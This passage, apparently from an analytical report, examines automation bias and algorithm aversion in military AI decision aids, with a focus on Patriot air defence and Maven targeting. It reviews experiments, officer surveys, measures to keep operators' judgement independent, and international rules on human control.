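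Cadets cannot have disagreed with correct advice that often. If they were right 77% of the time, only about 59 of their first answers in those trials were wrong. In the other 170 or so "rejections", the cadet must have already given the same answer as the AI and so had nothing to change. The public's figure has the same problem, since at least 300 of the 718 rejections were probably agreements.

The researchers caution that people may have kept their answers for reasons other than distrust, such as confidence in their own judgement. But people who already agreed with the machine were not rejecting its advice at all. The published figures therefore do not show how common algorithm aversion was, whether the two groups were equally prone to it, or whether it was more common than automation bias.

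### When it makes sense to take the advice

A person who is guessing has good reason to follow almost any adviser. Let *a* be the probability that a person's own answer is right and *r* the probability that the adviser is right. If friendly and enemy aircraft are equally common and the two make their mistakes independently, then when they disagree the probability that the person is right is

*a*(1 − *r*) / (*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*r*)

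This probability falls below one half when *r* is greater than *a*, so the person should change the answer if the adviser is more accurate than they are. The table gives it for someone with the average practice score in each group.

| Accuracy the person expects of the adviser | Chance a member of the public is right | Chance a cadet is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 32% | 59% |
| 80% | 21% | 46% |
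| 90% | 11% | 27% |

If both expected the AI to be right 70% of the time, a typical member of the public should have followed it whenever it disagreed with them, while a typical cadet should never have done so. The two groups could therefore behave very differently without either being more biased, and the observed gap is in the direction their difference in skill predicts.

Members of the public abandoned only about a third of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them. This was arguably too little reliance for someone whose own accuracy was near chance and who believed that the AI had been extensively tested. It was too much reliance given that the advice was random, but respondents had no good way to find out how accurate the advice was.

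Always following random advice would also lower accuracy much less for the public than for cadets. A member of the public would go from 52% to 50%, and a cadet from 77% to 50%.

The main objection is that the researchers deliberately limited this analysis to rounds in which people could check the AI's answer. Anyone who followed wrong advice in those rounds had evidence against it on the screen, as a biased operator does. But the public had scored only 52% during practice, with an unobscured picture, no time limit and the same instructions. Most apparently could not use the evidence or did not try. If they did not try, their errors reflect a lack of effort in an online survey more than trust in machines.

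The practice scores also weaken one of Horowitz and Kahn's original arguments for surveying the public, that there was no reason to expect ordinary adults to differ from the military personnel who would do such a job. Across all nine countries, the public averaged 2.65 right answers out of 5 in practice, barely above chance, while the cadets averaged nearly 4.

### Training, selection or three years

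The researchers tried to adjust for skill by using each person's practice score. Cadets still had about 60% lower odds than non-cadets of following wrong advice, and no other factor made a statistically significant difference.

But five practice pictures are a poor measure of individual skill. If every member of the matched public had been equally able, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual standard deviation was 0.25, so most of the differences between individual scores were probably luck. Adjusting for these scores removes only part of the difference in skill between the two groups, and some of the remaining difference will look like an effect of attending West Point.

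AI background was one of the factors without a significant effect. The cadets' greater knowledge of AI was one of the researchers' main reasons for expecting them to do better, so this result is some evidence against the theory that such knowledge protects people from automation bias. With only 870 trials, however, a modest effect could have gone undetected.

West Point also selects its students, and those it admits may already be more careful, or more motivated to do well on a military task, than other students. The researchers tested the cadets once, late in their education, and say that the study does not identify the cause. Testing cadets when they arrive and again before they graduate would help separate the effects of training from those of selection.

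Other differences between the groups complicate the comparison. Women made up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the matched public. The researchers matched the groups by age and education but apparently not by nationality, so the matched public seems to include young people from Russia, China and the other countries.

The cadets also took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common. The researchers argue that this matters little, because recognising an aircraft does not depend on technical knowledge and the average person is still a beginner with AI. The first point is reasonable for the practice scores but weaker for willingness to take an AI's advice, which could have risen as people found AI useful or fallen as they noticed its mistakes.

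### Seeing the label first

In both surveys, people committed to an answer before the adviser gave an opinion. A Patriot crew, by contrast, sees a symbol that the computer has already labelled, so its members may never form their own view. Researchers have also proposed answering first as a remedy for automation bias, so these experiments may have reduced the effect they were measuring.

The surveys also could not measure omission errors. People could not revise their first answer when they received no advice, so the researchers could not tell whether the lack of advice made anyone less attentive. A cadet who was careful in this task might still overlook an incoming missile that the computer failed to flag.

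In an Australian experiment reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play a gunner operating a remote weapon 500 metres from a checkpoint. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached or walked past friendly soldiers, and decided whether to shoot. In each clip, the stranger carried a rifle, a gun, a phone or a camera. The rules allowed participants to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

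Some clips had no labels, some had correct labels of the kind that object-recognition software attaches to things on the screen, and some had wrong ones. The labels were already there when the trainees made their decision, but neither the correct nor the wrong ones made a detectable difference. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees were confident enough in what they could see to ignore the software.

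That is a plausible reading, but the experiment was small. The trainees made about 970 decisions in all. If a third of these came with each kind of label, chance alone could produce a difference of six to eight percentage points between two of them, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The cadets at West Point followed wrong advice in about 8% of the trials that offered it, which is close to the smallest effect the Australian experiment could have detected.

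Its participants could also see what the software was labelling, whereas the Patriot crews in 2003 saw a symbol on a console, with no picture of the aircraft. A trainee who sees a camera in a man's hands can tell without software that it is not a rifle. The Australian result suggests that people may ignore a wrong label if they have good evidence of their own, but it does not show what they do without it.

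### Israeli personnel and strike approval

Military staff who approve air strikes review recommendations from other people or systems. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested their reactions using a close replica of a military's AI targeting system. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy civilian harm.

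Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer and one of the researchers, describes the result in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, but more detailed information removed the difference. He says that the experiments found no evidence of automation bias, but that a single study with clear limitations should be read cautiously.

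The result is evidence against the idea that soldiers trust a machine more than a person simply because it is a machine, but it is weaker evidence about whether they trust it too much. Suppose participants approved 70% of strikes on a human's advice and 60% on the machine's, while only 40% of the targets were valid. They would have favoured the human and still approved too many of the machine's recommendations. To detect automation bias, a study would need to include recommendations that the researchers knew to be wrong and participants had the means to reject.

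The smaller number of approvals on AI advice also does not prove algorithm aversion in the strict sense. An officer who hesitates before a strike that may kill many civilians could have good reason to want a person to be accountable for the intelligence. Whether the officer is too cautious depends on how reliable each source is.

The experiments also seem to conflict with reports that Israeli staff acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, but both could be accurate. Participants in an experiment consider a limited number of cases and know that researchers are watching. Staff in a war may have a long queue of names, commanders who want quick decisions, and a policy that already treats the system's output as good enough. The same person might hesitate in an experiment but approve nearly everything in a war.

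### What officers say they would trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about their trust in AI. Most were between 36 and 55, and the military draws its future generals and admirals from such officers.

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers describe something by several features, vary all of them at random, and work out how much each one matters. Each officer read nine descriptions, one at a time, of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war, and rated their trust in each on a five-point scale. The descriptions varied nine features, including the system's purpose, precision and degree of autonomy, the number of civilians it killed and soldiers it saved, and who regulated it.

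| Feature of the system | Average trust, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Substantial precision | 0.62 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Human and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| US regulation | 0.66 |

Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence or protecting troops than for strikes, and they trusted a fully autonomous system even less if it carried out strikes. Their trust depended little on whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on which other countries had adopted it.

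Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust. Moving from the fewest deaths to the most lowered trust by 0.31, nearly three times the difference between the highest and lowest precision. An officer has good reason to care about both, but precision is closer to how often a system's labels are right. Someone who rates a system as untrustworthy because it kills many civilians may mean that he would not want to use it, even if he thinks it identifies its targets correctly.

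*Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's article for a general audience at West Point's Modern War Institute, presents his survey as a test of willingness to work with AI on the battlefield. The 2026 article applies the results to strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war. The officers read about an army using a new technology against a strong opponent, which is closer to battlefield use. Lushenko argues that their attitudes probably carry over between levels of command, but the survey did not test this.

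In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked a similar question about future officers. Researchers had often assumed that young soldiers would readily trust AI. In a later article, Lushenko draws on this work to conclude that soldiers distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI that advises leaders, and that they do not want to hand decisions over entirely to machines.

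Lushenko takes his results as evidence against the claim that soldiers defer uncritically to machines. They do suggest that officers have conditions for trusting AI and can state them. One officer wrote of lethal systems with no human to hold accountable, "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy". But officers in the survey are told how precise a system is. A crew at a console sees a label with no error rate attached, so such conditions do not help the crew much.

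Stated distrust may not stop people from using a system. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve such technologies without trusting them. An officer in the war-college survey wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", then accepted that AI was a big part of the military's future. Such an officer might reject good advice out of distrust or follow bad advice despite doubting it.

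When the survey repeated a description, the officers' answers matched 87% of the time. This consistency means that the ratings measure something stable, but it does not show that they predict what an officer would do. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. Officers also know that their profession expects them to want human control and to care about civilians, and may answer accordingly. Even officers who sincerely hold these views might accept a wrong label during a busy night shift.

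The evidence on whether attitudes predict behaviour is mixed. In the nine-country survey, people who trusted AI more were more likely to take its advice, particularly when they heard that it was well tested. In the West Point comparison, the cadets and the matched public had similar average trust scores (0.61 and 0.59), but the public followed wrong advice more than twice as often. Individual trust scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

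## Measures meant to keep the operator's judgement independent

Researchers and armies have proposed several measures to keep an operator's judgement independent. The simplest is to tell a missile crew the system's error rate, which its console does not show. Most tests of these measures took place in laboratories, and a measure that makes operators doubt false alarms can also make them doubt real ones.

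### Telling operators how reliable the aid is

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested the effect of telling operators how reliable their aid is in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009). The aid imitated the identification friend-or-foe (IFF) devices that soldiers use to query a possible target, which can confirm a friend but otherwise answer "unknown". Twenty-four volunteers did a simulated identification task with and without the aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and told half of the volunteers how reliable it was.

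Volunteers who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their decisions to it better than those who did not. How much volunteers relied on the aid's answers correlated with their trust in those answers, but not with their beliefs about the aid's accuracy. The study had too few volunteers to rule out a modest link between those beliefs and reliance, but telling operators an aid's true reliability may not be enough by itself.

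Telling operators about a system's known faults beforehand takes no time during an engagement. One sentence at the change of watch would have been enough to tell the Gettysburg's crew that the ship's IFF was faulty.

It is difficult to give operators an accuracy figure that applies to the conditions they face. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Suppose that a fifth of the images come from such conditions and that accuracy there is exactly 30%. Accuracy on the remaining images would then be about 67%. An analyst who applied the 60% average to every image would overestimate the system's accuracy by a factor of two in poor conditions and slightly underestimate it in clear ones.

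McGuirl and Sarter tried a more specific warning in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006). Thirty instructor pilots flew simulated approaches with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw a continually updated estimate of its confidence. The second group stalled less often and was more likely to reverse a first response that was not working.

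A Patriot console could show something similar, since the computer's score for an aircraft already measures how close the track is to getting another label. But the Tornado fully met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a confidence display based on those criteria might have made the crew more certain of the wrong classification.

### Explaining why it errs

In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues had students judge whether slides of terrain around Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma, showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid indicated whether it had detected one. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. When the researchers explained why the aid might err, trust and reliance rose again, even when this was unwarranted.

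The explanation therefore worked against algorithm aversion and could produce automation bias. People who know why an error happened may feel that it is under control, even if they cannot recognise the next one.

A missile crew would benefit more from knowing when a label is doubtful. An instructor could have told the crews of 2003 that an aircraft beginning a steep descent might match the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and that the label would probably change if they waited. This advice is easy to give, but someone has to discover the fault first.

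*Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies of people working with AI. Romeo and Conti found that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI. Getting users to verify the advice for themselves looked more promising. The review mainly covers fields such as health care, law and public administration, where people usually have time to verify advice.

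### Answering before seeing the label

One design asks operators to reach their own view before they see the machine's answer, so that they can notice when the two disagree. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design on 199 people, along with two others in which the AI's answer came after a delay or only on request. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing an explanation did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an army that chose its software by user preference would tend to reject them.

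Having operators commit to an answer before they see the machine's gives only partial protection against automation bias. Holbrook's participants did this in every trial, yet they changed most of their identifications when a robot giving uninformative advice disagreed with them.

The measure also fits poorly with air defence. The label often draws a Patriot operator's attention to a track, so the console would have to hide it while the operator looked at the track's speed and height. In automatic mode, the operator does not have to give an answer.

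Analysts who choose buildings to strike could more easily assess targets before seeing the system's recommendation. To save time, they might do this for only a random tenth of the targets. Assessing 100 of 1,000 targets, at 20 minutes each, would take about 33 hours. Armies could also use these assessments to measure how well the analysts judge without the machine, which they need to know before counting them as a safeguard.

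### Training with unannounced false alarms

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) studied 24 volunteers using a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers let some volunteers experience the aid's rare failures during training, and those volunteers later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. A warning alone may not change people's behaviour in this way.

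The Defense Science Board wanted training of this kind for Patriot crews. Such training may teach crews to expect the wrong proportion of false alerts. If half of the alerts in the simulator are false, a crew may hold its fire too often in a war where 84% are real. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling crews how the exercise differs from the expected threat, without revealing which tracks are false.

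Trainers can also use false tracks in a simulator to measure how often a crew accepts them. If a crew refuses all 30 false tracks it receives, its true acceptance rate is probably below about 10%, with 95% confidence. Trainers must mix in real missiles, because a crew that refused everything would also get a perfect score on the false tracks. They would have to repeat the test as soldiers rotate through the unit.

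### A second post with different data

A second post helps only if it has evidence that the first lacks, such as an air force controller's list of returning aircraft.

Waiting for that evidence is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm the delay causes. Suppose that a crew would otherwise fire at once, that *p* of its alerts are real, and that the second post catches a share *c* of the false ones without rejecting any real missiles. If the delay lets an extra share *d* of the real missiles through, the crew should wait when

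*d* < ((1 − *p*) × *c* × C_false) / (*p* × C_miss)

If the second post catches 80% of false alerts and a missed missile is five times as bad as a mistaken launch, whether to call the post depends mostly on the share of alerts that are real. When 84% are real, the call is worthwhile only if the delay lets through fewer than about 3% of the missiles. When 30% are real, the limit is 37%. Calling may therefore be sensible in a war with few enemy missiles but reckless during a heavy attack.

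### Showing evidence before a verdict

Operators can treat Patriot's classification of a track as a recommendation, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did. A display that showed speed, height and IFF history on the main screen, followed by the classification, would make operators look at the evidence first.

Riggs's sources said nobody at Echo battery had time to call up the track's additional data. If the main screen had shown the data, the crew could have read it at a glance. During a heavy attack, however, showing figures for dozens of tracks would slow the crew down.

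The software could show only the evidence that conflicts with its label. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes how, as a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised fire on the wrong position and two of his own men were wounded. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team had all pointed to the same conclusion. He thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he opposes letting it make the decision in close combat. However, operators may take the absence of a flag as confirmation, which would lead to a new kind of omission error.

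### Ten seconds or several minutes

The times in this table are rough estimates based on how each measure works.

| Measure | Extra time per alert | Usable in a ten-second decision? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing reliability | None | Yes | A figure can be wrong for current conditions |
| Explaining errors | None | Yes, if the crew can see the warning signs | Can restore trust that the aid does not deserve |
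| Answering first | Seconds to many minutes | Rarely | Duplicated work |
| False alarms in training | None | Yes | Crews may refuse real alerts |
| Second post | Seconds to minutes | Only over a working data link | Missiles that arrive during the delay |
| Evidence before verdict | A glance to several minutes | Yes, for one or two figures | Crowded screens |

Measures that suit ten-second decisions mostly prepare the crew beforehand. They can make a crew readier to doubt a particular kind of label, but they don't provide new evidence about the object on the screen. For that, the crew usually needs another source and time to consult it.

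Commanders can gain time by slowing the system, for example by keeping it in semi-automatic mode while few missiles are coming. If they can't slow it, they have to accept that the human check at the moment of launch is nominal. In the earlier formula for mistaken engagements, *N* × *f* × *a*, they should then set *a*, the share of false labels that end in a launch, to 1. The computer's error rate would have to be low enough without help from the crew. Human judgement would still matter earlier, in deciding how narrow the criteria should be and when to permit automatic fire.

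Officers who plan strikes on buildings, by contrast, can largely choose their own pace. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces hit 13,000 targets in the first month. Former officials told him that the people behind the systems may be unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

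Another half-hour of review for each target would have required about 27 analysts working eight hours a day for that month. That seems manageable for a campaign of this size, although some targets move before analysts can finish a review.

### What the rules require

The Pentagon rewrote Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in January 2023. The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It also requires realistic testing, interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and training in what a system can and cannot do.

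Kahn notes that the directive's phrase about judgement is meant to cover the full range of systems and does not mean direct control of each one. Senior officials must approve some weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts certain supervised systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis appear to fit that description.

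The directive sets no limit on how often operators may accept false labels. Its 2012 version already required training and doctrine, but the Pentagon's test office continued to find that Patriot operators were poorly prepared for complex engagements. The office's reports are the closest thing to a public measurement of compliance, and they don't include acceptance rates.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on endorsing states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits well enough to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". It covers a wider range of tools than the directive and would apply to Maven as well as Patriot. But it is not legally binding, and it doesn't establish inspections or a common test of whether the training works.

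The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which works under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, has a similar clause in draft. According to its *Rolling text* (2025), states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The clause lists no measures, although other parts of the draft call for realistic simulations, training and understandable interfaces. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, welcomed the clause but urged states to discuss where the risk arises and what could prevent it.

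The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. At least one delegation had asked during the last session to keep the provisions on automation bias, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text affirms the need for human control and judgement but drops the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch does not mention the automation-bias provisions. The International Committee of the Red Cross had argued in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that human control is meaningful only if a weapon identifies and selects targets predictably and reliably enough.

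A smaller change directly affects training. The 2025 draft would have had states ensure that people understood a system's capabilities and limitations. In an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains that the revised wording requires only that the system can be understood, because understanding is difficult to ensure. An army could meet that standard with a good manual, even if its crews had learned little from it.

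The group defines an autonomous weapon by what a system can do, so Patriot would probably qualify because of its automatic mode, while Maven, which leaves the attack to people, probably would not. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control.

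Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the convention's review conference ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. The 128 member countries will keep talking until 2028.

### Changes to Maven after Minab

*Targeting Overhaul*, The Yeshiva World's summary of a September 2026 Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes that US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made after the strike on the school in Minab. The Maven targeting software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts decide whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military also added more publicly available information and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

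These measures address the failure that investigators reportedly found. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's systems did not share information. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blame the people who built the target lists.

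The added public information may provide an independent check because it comes from outside the military's authoritative databases. However, Maven cannot correct an outdated entry in those databases, so the same error could reappear in the next target list unless a person corrects the entry.

The new flags could also weaken the analysts' own checks. Suppose that 10 targets in 1,000 rest on outdated records and that analysts would catch five of them unaided. If the software flags eight and the analysts keep looking as carefully as before, together they should catch nine. If the analysts stop examining unflagged targets, the total drops to eight, which is still better than five. But if the software flags only four and the analysts rely on it completely, they will catch one fewer than they did without it.

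Bloomberg's report, as summarised, gives no figures for how many outdated records the revised system finds, and the Pentagon has not released its investigation of the strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticises the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, proposes mandatory human verification of lethal actions and independent boards to investigate every failure involving AI. The boards could find out what reviewers actually checked, which matters because verification by itself could become the same nominal approval.

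Outsiders can't supply the missing evidence, partly because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that an earlier version of Maven had made targeting more accurate. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the article's figures, which show that alleged American strikes in Somalia rose from 64 to 153 in the two years after Maven arrived, and the minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. The comparison cannot isolate the software's effect, because Washington had also designated part of the country an area of active hostilities shortly before Maven arrived.

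### Whether training can be enough

Kahn thinks placing a human in front of a machine gives false comfort, but she is optimistic about what armies can do. They control who uses a system, how those people train and what doctrine they follow, and they have decades of experience with automated equipment. Her earlier report with Probasco and Kinoshita likewise recommends training, better design and better procedures. Bahner's experiment supports this view, as does Wang and colleagues' finding that people adjust to a disclosed error rate.

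Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a nearly autonomous weapon. Keating is also sceptical, arguing that the danger may come more from how people behave around AI systems than from the systems themselves. The record of Patriot training supports their doubts, because the problems persisted for years after two fatal accidents made them obvious.

The Army did little to follow up Hawley's promising programme of deliberate practice, so Kahn's side could reply that training never got a proper trial. That is a fair defence of training in principle, but armies have to plan for the training they can sustain with soldiers who change posts every few years.

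The disagreement depends partly on how long the effect of training lasts. Bahner's volunteers learned about the aid's failures and faced new ones within a single laboratory study, whereas a missile crew might wait years for its first false track in combat. An army could measure how long the effect lasts by giving trained crews unannounced false tracks after one month, six months and a year, and recording how many they accept.
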